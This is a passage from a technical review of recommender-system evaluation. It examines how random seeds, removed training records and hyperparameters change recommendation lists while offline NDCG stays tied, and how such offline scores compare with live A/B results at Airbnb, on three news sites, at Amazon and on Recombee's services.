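The size of that change is hard to judge. Oh and colleagues write that two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, but this doesn't fit the $p$ of 0.9 they recommend. With that $p$ and 5,597 positions, two random orders would score about 0.002. They would score 0.5 if every depth counted equally, so the published values may describe the order of the whole catalogue more than its first page. But Oh and colleagues also report that top-ten Jaccard similarity fell in a similar way.

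A single record can have such an effect because each training update starts from the result of the previous one. Leaving out the record changes one update, and the differences accumulate over the updates that follow. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the actual next item highly, so it does little to determine the order of the other items. Those items are unlabelled, and their order relative to one another does not affect NDCG.

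The timing of the removed interaction also matters. For LatentCross, removing a random user's first interaction gave an RBO of 0.86, and removing the last gave 0.96. Oh and colleagues explain that the model trains on the data in time order, so an early change affects more of the later updates. Their algorithm, CASPER, looks for the interaction with the most later interactions linked to it through a shared user or item. Removing that interaction lowered the RBO to 0.67.

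Betello and colleagues removed up to ten interactions from every user and found that recent ones mattered most. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, dropping everyone's last ten films cut NDCG by 56%, because the model no longer had data on what people had watched lately. Dropping the first ten changed NDCG by only 0.07%, but the new recommendation lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.368 with the originals, compared with 0.569 when only the seed changed. For GRU4Rec on the New York data, dropping the first ten check-ins gave a similarity of 0.075, only slightly below the 0.083 from a new seed, so most of the change there may be training noise.

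When a site retrains on fresh logs, far more than one record changes. The model it deploys next month may therefore produce noticeably different lists from the model it tested, even if both have the same NDCG.

Teams can reduce this instability. In *FINEST* (2024), Oh, Ustun and colleagues fine-tune a recommender on randomly altered data and penalise it for departing from its original lists. They report more stable lists with no loss of accuracy. Gabbolini and colleagues instead built each user's or item's vector partly from the vectors of similar users or items. This raised the similarity between runs in all 15 combinations of method and dataset, and accuracy on less popular items usually held steady or improved. But stable lists, though easier to test, aren't necessarily better. On MovieLens, the similarity between BPR-MF runs rose from 0.78 to 0.95, while recall of less popular films in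 the top ten fell from 0.051 to 0.039.

### Settings that favour bestsellers

Changing hyperparameters can push every user's list in the same direction, for example towards popular items. In *On the discriminative power of Hyper-parameters in Cross-Validation*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2019) ran 3,150 configurations of one recommender on MovieLens-1M. Random pairs of configurations usually differed significantly in novelty (how little-known the recommended films were). But they usually differed in NDCG too, so most pairs were not tied on NDCG.

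Jannach and colleagues looked for settings that changed the recommendations at little cost in accuracy. They used about 404,000 ratings of 963 films and measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical error in a predicted star rating. They varied two settings:

- **Training rounds.** Funk-SVD, a matrix-factorisation model, had its lowest error after 50 to 60 rounds. Around that point, its recommendations were close to their most popular and covered relatively few films. With more rounds the error rose slightly, and the model recommended a wider range of films that were slightly less popular.
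- **Regularisation.** A factorisation machine, a related type of model, had its lowest error at a regularisation strength of 10 to 15. Weaker regularisation raised the error a little, reduced the popularity of the recommended films and greatly increased the number of different films.

In both cases, tuning for the lowest error moved recommendations towards bestsellers, and some overfitting moved them away. Varying Funk-SVD's embedding size beyond a certain point made little difference.

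RMSE is a poor guide to whether rankings are equally good. Jannach and colleagues also tested a version of the factorisation machine that sets its own regularisation, and its recommendations resembled those of a weakly regularised one. Its RMSE was 0.846, against 0.814 for the version they tuned by hand, and it covered 597 films, against 286. But when both versions ranked the whole catalogue, 3.5% of the self-regulating version's top-ten recommendations matched a held-out five-star rating, against 9.3% for the hand-tuned version. A team tuning on NDCG over the full catalogue would probably not have considered the two versions tied. The effect on coverage reversed on another film dataset, from Yahoo, where the self-regulating version covered 29 of 1,041 films and the hand-tuned version covered 105.

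The choice of offline metric can favour bestsellers. In another experiment, Jannach and colleagues took Funk-SVD's recommendations and removed every film with fewer than 200 ratings. When the model ranked all films, this doubled precision (the share of recommended items that are relevant) from 0.057 to 0.114. When it ranked only films the user had rated in the test set, precision fell from 0.415 to 0.384.

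They also compared different algorithms, several of which tied on NDCG. A nearest-neighbour model scored 0.849 and a matrix-factorisation model called Koren-MF scored 0.848, but their top-ten lists had only 1% of items in common on average. A simple ranking by average rating also scored 0.849 but shared 64% of its items with the nearest-neighbour model, so the NDCG scores could not be used to predict which pair would overlap more.

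Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, show how an obscure setting can have a large effect. They studied UserKNN, which recommends what similar users liked, and varied three settings:

- whether users with opposite tastes count, in which case their dislikes act as recommendations;
- whether two users' similarity depends on all their ratings or only on items both have rated;
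- whether one or two similar users must have rated an item before the model can recommend it.

They took a real record of who had rated which books and replaced the ratings with invented ones, following five scenarios. Popularity lift is the percentage by which the recommended books are more popular than the books in users' own histories. Some settings tied on NDCG@10 to three decimals:

| Scenario | Setting | NDCG@10 | Popularity lift |
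|---|---|---|---|
| All users rate popular books low | Opposites count, shared items only, one neighbour | 0.001 | +152% |
| All users rate popular books low | Opposites excluded, all items, one neighbour | 0.001 | −36% |
| Only users with long histories rate popular books low | Opposites count, all items, two neighbours | 0.003 | +58% |
| Only users with long histories rate popular books low | Opposites excluded, all items, one neighbour | 0.003 | −16% |

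The top two rows match the standard settings of two software libraries, Cornac and LensKit, so researchers could run "UserKNN" in both and reach opposite conclusions about popularity bias. However, a printed score of 0.003 covers anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, so tied models could differ in accuracy by up to about 40%. All of these models also rank badly, and the invented ratings are deliberately extreme. The study is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect on a working site.

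### Re-ranking at equal precision

Many sites adjust a model's list after scoring, and the strength of that adjustment is another hyperparameter. In *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020) selected ten items from each user's 100 highest-scoring ones. Their method, Calibrated Popularity, uses a weight between 0 and 1 to balance predicted relevance against how well the list's mix of popular, middling and obscure items matches the user's history.

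On MovieLens-1M, a weight of 0.2 lowered precision by about 0.001, from 0.22. Coverage, the Gini coefficient, and all measures of fit to users' tastes and of exposure for film directors improved significantly. A weight of 0.9 lowered precision by about 0.03. On Last.fm data, no weight lowered precision.

They also tuned their method and three other re-rankers to a precision of about 0.21 on MovieLens. Mismatch here is the average distance between the popularity mix of a user's history and that of the recommended list, and lower is better.

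| Method | Coverage | Gini coefficient | Mismatch with users' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking (precision 0.22) | 2.9% | 0.950 | 0.610 |
| Personalised long-tail promotion | 10.7% | 0.888 | 0.485 |
| Discrepancy minimisation | 12.7% | 0.734 | 0.478 |
| FA*IR | 7.0% | 0.904 | 0.301 |
| Calibrated Popularity | 7.6% | 0.900 | 0.233 |

Discrepancy minimisation and Calibrated Popularity have equal precision, but discrepancy minimisation has the widest coverage and Calibrated Popularity best matches users' tastes. The choice between them depends on whether the site's priority is to show its whole catalogue or to give each user a familiar mix. However, the underlying model was an extreme case because it drew almost all its recommendations from 111 films, which left unusually large room for improvement. The two methods are also tied on precision rather than NDCG.

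### Configurations that behaved alike

Some hyperparameters seem to have little effect on recommendations. Schmidt and Hahn (2020), in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, compared matrix-factorisation models with six embedding sizes from 16 to 512, all within 0.02 of each other in RMSE. For each model, they determined which items it could recommend to anyone, given a suitable history of ratings. With list length held constant, the models differed on at most 0.25% of items on MovieLens and 0.115% on Last.fm. Their predicted ratings were also very close. This agrees with what Jannach and colleagues found for embedding size, and suggests that models with tied accuracy do not always differ greatly.

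The gaps were larger when list length also varied, up to 16% on MovieLens and 29% on Last.fm. But a longer list can include more items under any model, so these gaps are weak evidence of how much configurations with equal accuracy differ.

The method may overstate how much the models agree. When one model can reach more items than another, Schmidt and Hahn count only the items in the smaller set that are missing from the larger one. If one model can recommend 1,000 items and another can recommend the same 1,000 plus 4,000 more, the count is zero. They took their models from an earlier study, which had found that larger embeddings made many more items reachable. Two models that can reach the same items may also show them to different users, or with very different frequency.

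### Whether different lists have different value

None of these experiments can show whether users would have preferred one list to the other, because the datasets contain no response to most of the items that changed. In drug discovery, a laboratory can fill in such gaps by testing every pair of molecule and protein. Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) used data of this kind in *From Benchmarks to the Bench*. Their models rank molecules by how likely they are to act on a given protein, or proteins by how likely a given molecule is to act on them.

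Three training runs used the same data, architecture and training objective but different random seeds. Their average precision, a ranking score from 0 to 1, was between 0.908 and 0.922. On a separate catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins, the top-ten lists from two seeds shared an average of 2.2 molecules or 1.9 proteins. Random lists would share about 0.2, so the models had learned something in common, but a laboratory that tested the top ten would have tested mostly different candidates depending on the seed.

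To test whether the choice of seed affected the number of hits, Qiu and colleagues used 70 molecules and 65 proteins for which published measurements covered all 4,550 pairs. They counted a pair as a hit if the molecule blocked at least 70% of the protein's activity at a set dose. With five candidates per query, no seed had a clear advantage in mean hits, and the 95% interval for every difference between seeds included zero. The result held after they removed the pairs used in training or model selection.

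The number of hits for a single query did differ between seeds, by an average of 0.32 when choosing molecules and 0.55 when choosing proteins. Qiu and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the models are equivalent. They measured hits on a smaller set than they used for overlap, and they could have missed a modest difference in the mean.

The same study compared 13 published models from different research groups, which had different training data and were not matched for accuracy. In 70% of comparisons, two models' top-ten protein lists had nothing in common. One model averaged 2.35 hits among five proteins and another averaged 1.11, while choosing at random would give 0.61. Lists from the different seeds also overlapped little, but their mean hits did not clearly differ.

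High overlap is more informative than low overlap because it limits how much two models can differ in value. Suppose any item earns at most 0.03 clicks per visit, whatever its position. Two top-ten lists that share nine items can differ by at most 0.03 clicks per visit. Two lists with no items in common can differ by up to 0.3, or not at all. Low overlap shows which slots could make the models differ in value, but finding out whether they do requires outcomes for the items in those slots.

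## Live tests of configurations tied on offline accuracy

A live test supplies the missing outcomes because real users respond to the items that changed. In two experiments, engineers varied a single hyperparameter, found settings with equal or nearly equal held-out NDCG, and measured how users reacted to them. Airbnb published the first in 2020. The second ran on three newspaper sites and was published in 2023.

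### Airbnb's push towards cheaper listings

*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of decision trees and a factorisation machine that Airbnb's engineers worked on while a neural network ranked the site's listings. On test data, both alternatives performed comparably to the network, but the listings they moved up were "quite different". The paper gives no overlap figures, and these were different algorithms rather than configurations of one. The team tried to combine the models' strengths by feeding the outputs of the two alternatives into the network, and later replaced this combined model with a deeper network trained on ten times as much data.

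The live experiment appears in a later paper, *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2020). The team had noticed that guests tended to book listings that cost less than the median of their search results, and suspected that the model ranked cheap listings too low.

Airbnb trained its model on pairs of listings, one that the guest booked and one that the guest did not. If $s$ is the score the model gives a listing, the booking loss for a pair is

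$$L_{\text{book}}=-\log\sigma(s_{\text{booked}}-s_{\text{not booked}}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is small when the booked listing scores well above the other. To add a preference for low prices, the engineers gave each pair a second label for which listing was cheaper, and mixed the two losses with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{price}}=-\log\sigma(s_{\text{cheaper}}-s_{\text{dearer}}),\qquad L=\alpha L_{\text{book}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{price}}$$

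With $\alpha=1$ the model learns only from bookings. With $\alpha=0$ it learns to sort by price.

The effect of values in between can be worked out for an idealised model that fits every kind of pair separately. Suppose that for one kind of pair, guests who book one of the two choose the dearer listing with probability $p$. The expected loss is then lowest when

$$\sigma(s_{\text{dearer}}-s_{\text{cheaper}})=\alpha p$$

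so the model puts the dearer listing first only if $p$ exceeds $1/(2\alpha)$. That threshold is 50% for $\alpha=1$, 56% for $\alpha=0.9$ and 62.5% for $\alpha=0.8$. Lowering $\alpha$ first reverses the pairs where guests only just preferred the dearer listing, and reversing a nearly even pair costs very little NDCG. A real network shares its parameters across all pairs and follows this rule only roughly, but it explains why a team can lower $\alpha$ some way before the offline score reacts.

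Haldar and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to the smallest value that still gave the same offline NDCG as the existing model. They don't report that value or how closely the two NDCG scores matched. In the A/B test, the average price of search results fell by 3.3%, as intended, but bookings fell by 0.67%.

They attribute this to the offline test re-ranking only the top results in the logs, while the live model ranked the entire inventory. The old model had put all the logged listings near the top, so a cheap one among them was probably decent. A preference for low prices would also lift cheap listings that the old model had ranked low, often with good reason, and the offline test contained none of those.

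This is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment that isolates it. A live test could have let the new model re-rank only the old model's top results and checked whether the loss of bookings disappeared. The models may also have been less closely tied than the paper implies. The same paper mentions significant differences in bookings between models whose NDCG differed by as little as 0.7%, and *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes an offline gain of 0.3% as promising for a significant gain in bookings. An unnoticed NDCG loss of a few tenths of a percent might therefore account for part of the drop. The relation is loose, though, since in 2018 a change that raised offline NDCG by about 1% brought no significant live improvement.

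The $\alpha$ test was the third of four attempts to get prices right, each compared with the same two-layer network:

| Change to the model | Offline NDCG | Average price of results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take price out of the network and subtract a separate price term from the score | Lower | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Force the score to fall as price rises, whatever the other features | Not reported | Similar | −1.6% |
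| Add the price loss, weighted by $\alpha$ | Equal | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Compare each listing with an ideal listing for the search | Not reported | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The first failure was foreseeable from offline NDCG, but the third was not. The fourth model turns the query and the user into a vector that represents the ideal listing, and ranks listings by their distance from it. It succeeded while also lowering prices, so cheaper results alone did not put guests off. The team had found that the gap between booked and displayed prices varied widely by city and was much larger in less popular destinations. A uniform preference for cheap listings ignores that variation. Plots of score against price had also suggested that the original network already favoured cheaper listings, and the team concluded that strengthening this preference had sacrificed quality.

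Logged results can also understate an improvement. *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (2022) describes a model that made search results more varied. The model raised NDCG by 0.2% on the usual test set and by 1.5% in the live test, where bookings rose by 0.29%.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also says that offline tests are inaccurate because they cover only what the logging model displayed. It adds that NDCG and conversion are often inconsistent.

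### The danger of the most extreme tied setting

Lowering $\alpha$ until just before NDCG drops is less cautious than it looks. It gives the largest price effect without a measured loss in NDCG, but it doesn't limit any harm from favoring cheap listings that the offline test misses. Suppose each step down in $\alpha$ reduces bookings by 0.1% through poor listings that are absent from the log. A team that stops after one step loses 0.1% of bookings, while a team that takes seven steps because NDCG has not moved loses 0.7%.

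Measurement noise makes this worse. Suppose each step also lowers the true NDCG by 0.001, and the measured score at each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the team tries ten steps and picks the furthest one that scores at least as well as the baseline, it loses true NDCG about 47% of the time, and loses 0.002 or more about 24% of the time. This rule tends to select a setting whose measured score is too high by chance, as does picking the setting with the highest measured NDCG.

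The same applies to any hyperparameter that trades NDCG against something else, such as profit margin, advertising or the share of new items. A team learns more by testing a mild setting live alongside the extreme one. If bookings rise with the mild setting and fall with the extreme one, the idea was sound but the team took it too far. If they fall with both, the direction was wrong. Airbnb reports only one value of $\alpha$, so its result doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

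### Giving up some NDCG and gaining bookings

Later in the same paper, Haldar and colleagues describe a setting that they chose while accepting some loss of NDCG, and this time bookings rose. The aim was to correct for position bias. Guests look more often at listings near the top, so a booking depends on the old ranking as well as on the listing:

$$P(\text{booking})=P(\text{relevant})\times P(\text{examined})$$

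A model trained on bookings therefore partly learns to reproduce its predecessor's order. To separate the two factors, the team gave the network each listing's logged position as an input during training, then set that input to zero for every listing when ranking for users.

The network came to rely on the position input, and without it, NDCG was about 1.3% below that of a model that had never had it. The remedy was dropout, which set the position to zero for a random share of listings during training so that the network also learned to rank without it. The dropout rate must be high enough to keep the network from depending on position, but low enough that it can still learn the effect of position.

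To choose the dropout rate, the engineers computed NDCG twice for each candidate rate, once with positions set to zero and once with the real positions. The first score measures how well the model ranks by relevance, and the difference between the two measures how much the network attributes to position. The engineers looked for a rate at which the difference was large and the first score had not dropped too far, instead of maximizing the first score alone, and chose 0.15.

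The A/B test compared the new model with the same network without any position input. The new model raised bookings by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%, so revenue per booking rose by about 1.1%. The paper doesn't give the final model's NDCG relative to the control, and the team did not test other dropout rates live. The result supports correcting for position bias, but it can't show that a dropout rate of 0.15 was better than a rate with a higher NDCG.

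The team's explanation for the extra revenue is also relevant to the $\alpha$ experiment. Price is an easy feature to learn from, so Airbnb's early models relied on it heavily and ranked cheap listings high. Guests then booked cheap listings partly because of their position, and later models trained on those bookings overestimated how much guests wanted low prices. If this is right, the logs used to check the $\alpha$ model were biased towards cheap listings, and an offline test on them would have scored a model with the same bias too highly.

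### A popularity penalty on three news sites

Verachtert, Craps and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Popularity Punishing Hyperparameter on ItemKNN Recommendation Performance*, provide more detail, with five settings, three sites and measures of catalogue coverage. Their recommender displays three articles below the one a person has just read. It uses ItemKNN, a nearest-neighbour method that looks for articles with many readers in common. If $U_i$ is the set of people who read article $i$, the similarity between the current article $i$ and a candidate $j$ is

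$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{|U_i\cap U_j|}{|U_i|\cdot|U_j|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method penalizes popular candidates, and it is unrelated to Airbnb's $\alpha$. At 0 there is no penalty, and the method recommends whatever most of the current article's readers also read. At 0.5 the ranking is the same as with cosine similarity. At 1 the method divides by the candidate's full readership.

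Suppose a site has 300,000 readers, and 1,000 of them have read an article about a football club. For each of three candidates, the table gives the number of shared readers divided by $|U_j|^\alpha$. It omits the factor $|U_i|$, which is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the order.

| Candidate | Readers | Shared readers | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
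| The day's top story | 100,000 | 300 | **300** | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Another article about the club | 2,000 | 150 | 150 | **3.35** | 0.075 |
| An obscure notice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | **0.5** |

A third of the site's readers opened the top story, so we would expect about 333 of the 1,000 football readers to have opened it by chance. Its 300 shared readers are therefore no evidence of a connection, yet it ranks first at $\alpha=0$. The second club article would have about seven shared readers by chance, but it has 150. At $\alpha=1$, the obscure notice ranks first because of a single reader.

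Clark, Kveton and colleagues describe a similar control for films in a product announcement, *Introducing popularity tuning for Similar-Items in Amazon Personalize*. A popularity discount of 0.4 moved the thriller *Seven* from third to fourth among the recommendations for *The Lion King*, and children's films such as *Aladdin* moved up. Clark and colleagues give no live results.

For the offline test, Verachtert and colleagues used eight days of data from each site. On each of the last six days, the model had to predict the last article a user read between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., given only the article before it. For the live test, they ran a series of trials on each site. In every trial, 75% of users got recommendations with $\alpha=0.5$ and 25% got one of the other values. They retrained the models every 15 minutes on the latest day of data.

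| Site | $\alpha$ | Offline NDCG@3 | Click-through compared with $\alpha=0.5$ | Coverage | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP1 | 0 | 8.52% | −6.40% | 71% | 0.91 |
| | 0.2 | 9.15% | −4.05% | 87% | 0.89 |
| | 0.5 | 7.68% | 0 | 94% | 0.83 |
| | 0.7 | 5.27% | −4.82% | 97% | 0.79 |
| | 1 | 0.70% | −21.26% | 95% | 0.76 |
| NP2 | 0 | 5.54% | −3.28% | 57% | 0.92 |
| | 0.2 | 6.43% | −1.28% | 78% | 0.90 |
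| | 0.5 | 6.41% | 0 | 93% | 0.83 |
| | 0.7 | 4.47% | −6.12% | 94% | 0.78 |
| | 1 | 1.07% | −26.45% | 94% | 0.76 |
| NP3 | 0 | 6.44% | −6.87% | 78% | 0.91 |
| | 0.2 | 7.02% | −3.91% | 94% | 0.90 |
| | 0.5 | 6.48% | 0 | 97% | 0.80 |
| | 0.7 | 4.16% | −6.93% | 100% | 0.70 |
| | 1 | 0.40% | −31.60% | 99% | 0.70 |

Two pairs of settings have almost the same NDCG. On NP3, $\alpha=0$ scored 6.44% and $\alpha=0.5$ scored 6.48%, but $\alpha=0$ had 6.87% lower click-through. It also recommended 78% of the catalogue, compared with 97% for $\alpha=0.5$, and had a Gini coefficient of 0.91, compared with 0.80. On NP2, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$ scored 6.43% and 6.41%, and click-through differed by only 1.28%, but coverage differed by 15 percentage points. The control group was three times as large as the other, which may have raised its coverage a little by giving it more chances to receive any given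 article. The Gini coefficient should be less sensitive to group size.

Treating both pairs as tied is reasonable. ItemKNN only counts readers, so its results don't vary between seeds, and the remaining noise comes from the choice of users and days. The paper doesn't give the number of test users. If we assume 100,000 a day and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the per-user difference in NDCG, the standard error over six days would be about 0.00026. The gaps are 0.0004 on NP3 and 0.0002 on NP2.

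The NP3 tie arises because NDCG rises with $\alpha$ up to 0.2 and then falls, so a setting below 0.2 can have the same score as one above it. One ranks bestsellers too high and the other ranks lesser-known articles too high, but NDCG reflects only the size of the error. Other hyperparameters whose best value is in the middle of their range, such as regularisation strength, can produce ties in the same way.

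Tuning on NDCG alone would have selected $\alpha=0.2$ on all three sites, but $\alpha=0.5$ had the highest click-through on each. The mismatch was most striking on NP1, where $\alpha=0.2$ led by 19% in NDCG but got 4.05% fewer clicks per display. The offline test did identify the worst setting, $\alpha=1$, which reduced click-through by 21% to 32%.

Verachtert and colleagues attribute the mismatch to popularity bias. Many people read the top stories whatever they were reading before, so a model scores well in the offline test by predicting the top stories for everyone. On the live site, the recommendations appear below an article, and people who want more on its subject don't click on unrelated top stories. The offline test also credits the model for predicting any article the person read next, however they got there. If someone returns to the front page and opens the top story, the test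 counts a success for $\alpha=0$, although that person might not have clicked on a recommendation for the same story.

Configurations with similar click-through can also differ in how much of the catalogue they recommend, which a publisher would miss by looking only at clicks. On NP3, $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.7$ lost almost the same share of click-through, 6.87% and 6.93%. One drew nearly all its recommendations from the most popular articles, while the other recommended every article at least once and had a Gini coefficient of 0.70.

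### How much of the click difference could be chance

The paper reports neither confidence intervals nor the length of the trials. Verachtert's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Dynamics in Online Recommender Systems* (2023), repeats the tables and omits the same details. But the paper gives daily clicks for each site, which is enough for a rough estimate.

If a site gets $c$ clicks on recommendations a day and a trial lasts $T$ days, the treatment group produces about $0.25cT$ clicks and the control group $0.75cT$. The relative difference in click-through then has a standard error of approximately

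$$\mathrm{SE}\approx k\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.25\,cT}+\frac{1}{0.75\,cT}}$$

The factor $k$ would be 1 if all clicks were independent. They aren't, because some people click far more than others. A later test on the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet gives an idea of the correction. The variances of click-through reported by Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026), in *ZoRRO*, are 3 to 3.5 times what independent clicks would produce, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.8. Using that value and assuming that each trial lasted a week:

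| Site | Clicks per day | Standard error after a week | Difference at $\alpha=0$ | Difference at $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP1 | 25,000 | 1.0% | −6.40% | −4.05% |
| NP2 | 14,000 | 1.3% | −3.28% | −1.28% |
| NP3 | 160,000 | 0.4% | −6.87% | −3.91% |

The NP3 result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tied settings differ by 6.87%, and the standard error would be about 1% even after one day. On NP2, the difference is about one standard error after a week, and a trial would need roughly 30 days for it to reach two. Those two settings may well be equally good for clicks. If the daily figures include clicks on other parts of the page, all the standard errors are larger, but the NP3 difference is large enough that it would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

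The trials ran in different periods, but within each trial the control and treatment groups used the site at the same time, so a big news story affected both. The difference in periods matters more when comparing two treatments with each other, such as $\alpha=0$ with $\alpha=0.7$ on NP3. The choice of periods also limits how far the results generalise. During an election week, more people may want the top story wherever they are on the site, and $\alpha=0$ might then lose less.

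### Similar scores and a different mix of news

The Ekstra Bladet test shows that two recommenders with similar scores can also differ in what they show a newspaper's readers. It compared two different algorithms, so it is weaker evidence about hyperparameters. ZoRRO has no training phase and scores articles by how recent they are and how closely they resemble what the user has read. NRMS is a neural network that learns from users' click histories. In November 2024, Kruse and colleagues ran each for six days on about 208,000 users.

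| | ZoRRO | NRMS |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out NDCG@10 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| Live click-through rate | 4.19% | 4.33% |
| Share of general news in the top five | 47.2% | 21.3% |
| Share of sport in the top five | 27.1% | 41.1% |
| Average time between oldest and newest article in the top five | 9 h 50 min | 20 h 40 min |

The NDCG gap of 0.004 is weak grounds for preferring ZoRRO, because AUC, another accuracy score, had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.004 across retrainings of NRMS, depending on how the team represented the articles. In the live test, ZoRRO's click-through rate was 3.2% lower, a difference of more than three standard errors based on the reported variances.

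Kruse and colleagues suggest that the offline data favoured ZoRRO because that data came largely from the front page, where recent articles do well. The live recommendations appeared further down the page and were chosen from a constantly changing pool of 250 popular recent articles.

ZoRRO and NRMS differed less in clicks than in content. In the live test, ZoRRO gave general news more than twice the share that NRMS did, and an editor could reasonably accept 3% fewer clicks for that. Part of the difference in content was already visible offline, where general news made up 46.9% of ZoRRO's top five and 18.7% of NRMS's. Crime coverage was harder to predict from the offline test, falling from 18.4% of ZoRRO's recommendations there to 1.6% on the live site.

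## Live comparisons of many models: how well offline scores predict the winner

The Airbnb and news-site experiments each varied one hyperparameter. Other companies have compared larger sets of models and counted how often the one with the better offline score also did better with users. The published rates range from below chance to 97%. Much of that spread comes from which models the teams compared. Few of the comparisons were between models with tied offline scores.

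### Amazon's 114 pairs of rankers

The highest rate of agreement between offline and live winners comes from product search at Amazon. Wang and colleagues tested 114 pairs of ranking models live by interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and credits each model for what people buy. They measured units purchased over billions of queries. They then scored the models offline and counted the pairs in which the same model won both offline and live.

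The paper gives percentages, from which the counts below follow. All the metrics cover the top ten results.

| Offline metric | All 114 pairs | 101 pairs with a significant live difference | Other 13 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG, label is whether the shopper bought the product | 107 (93.9%) | 98 (97.0%) | 9 |
| Average of the same labels, no position discount | 105 (92.1%) | 98 (97.0%) | 7 |
| NDCG, label is the estimated probability of purchase | 86 (75.4%) | 79 (78.2%) | 7 |

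On the 101 clear pairs, NDCG did no better than a plain average of the labels. It was right on nine of the 13 unclear pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well 13% of the time. The 95% interval for its accuracy on the unclear pairs runs from 42% to 87%, so they are weak evidence of how NDCG performs when two models are close.

The 13 pairs had similar live results, whereas a team choosing between tied configurations is comparing models with similar NDCG scores. The study doesn't report agreement separately for small and large NDCG gaps, so its results don't help that team.

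The study also omits a base rate. If most of the pairs set a new candidate against an older model and the candidate usually won, always picking the newer model would score well without any offline metric, and 93.9% would be less impressive. However, the probability labels scored lower on the same pairs, which shows that the choice of offline metric mattered.

The study's 113 distinct models form 6,328 possible pairs. Amazon's test set is so large that a paired test found a significant NDCG difference in 99.0% of them, with gaps as small as 0.00013. This test accounts for query noise but not for variation between training runs. The live test could not separate 13 of its 114 pairs. A team can therefore be very sure which of two models has the higher NDCG even when the difference in sales is too small to measure.

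### What the purchase-probability labels changed

Changing only the labels caused the fall from 93.9% to 75.4%. To estimate the probability of purchase, Wang and colleagues divided a product's purchases by the number of times people saw it, with a correction for position. They don't explain the drop, but an invented example suggests a possible reason. For the query "phone charger", a site has shown product X 10,000 times and sold it 300 times, a rate of 3%, and has shown product Y 50 times and sold it five times, a rate of 10%.

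With purchase labels, a model that ranks X first gets credit in 300 searches and a model that ranks Y first gets credit in five. With probability labels, Y has the higher label in every search. If Y is the better product, showing it more would raise sales, but its 10% estimate comes from five purchases and has a standard error of about four percentage points. Purchase labels and live metrics that count units sold both mostly reward volume.

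The two kinds of label often rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation between the two orderings of Amazon's models was 0.364 with linear gain and 0.485 with exponential gain. If there were no ties, 32% of model pairs were ordered differently with linear gain and 26% with exponential gain. Two configurations that tie with one kind of label may well differ with the other.

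### Five configurations on each of five services

Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tested a case closer to the tuning problem, because all their candidates were configurations of one algorithm. They worked with Recombee, which supplies recommenders to other businesses. The algorithm computes item vectors by matrix factorisation and recommends the nearest neighbours of items a user has viewed. They varied the embedding size, regularisation and data preparation, and chose settings with different offline scores rather than tied ones. Five configurations then ran side by side for 18 days on each of five services: a liquor shop, a pet shop, a fashion shop, a wholesaler of African goods and a video-streaming site.

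The offline metric was recall at various cutoffs. The standard version hides each of a user's items in turn and predicts it from all the others, including later ones. The time-aware version uses only what came before. Kasalický and colleagues also tried weighting each hidden item by

$$p(i)^{-\beta}$$

where $p(i)$ is the item's relative popularity. At $\beta=0$ every item counts equally. At $\beta=0.3$, finding an item counts four times as much as finding one that is 100 times more popular, and at $\beta=1$ it counts 100 times as much.

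The configuration with the highest standard recall also had the highest live click-through rate in 12.86% of cases, below the 20% expected from picking one of five at random. With time-aware recall at $\beta=0.3$, this rose to 34.29%. Stronger penalties did not keep improving the result.

The 13% and 34% match 9 and 24 successes out of 70, since there were 14 cutoffs from 1 to 50 on each of five services. These 70 cases are far from independent, because recall@9 and recall@10 will nearly always pick the same one of five models. If the cases were independent, 24 successes would be three standard deviations above chance. In the opposite extreme, where all cutoffs agree, the study has only five cases, one per service. Random choice would then get at least two right 26% of the time and none right 33% of the time, so neither 34% nor 13% would be clearly different from chance.

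The better figure also looks stronger because Kasalický and colleagues chose the metric and evaluated it on the same five services. They tried 21 values of $\beta$ with both versions of recall, 42 metrics in all, and reported the best one. Choosing the metric on four services, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating this for each service in turn would give a fairer estimate.

The live metric may also be biased toward popular items. It counted a recommendation as successful if the user opened any of the recommended items within ten minutes, by any route. A shopper who saw a bestseller among the recommendations and then opened it from the front page would count as a success. If so, the live ranking of the five configurations would make a popularity penalty look less useful than it is.

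The study is good evidence that choosing the configuration with the highest recall doesn't reliably pick the best of five, but weak evidence for $\beta=0.3$ in particular. A moderate penalty is consistent with the news-site experiment, where click-through was also highest at a middle setting.

### Small improvements to models that already worked

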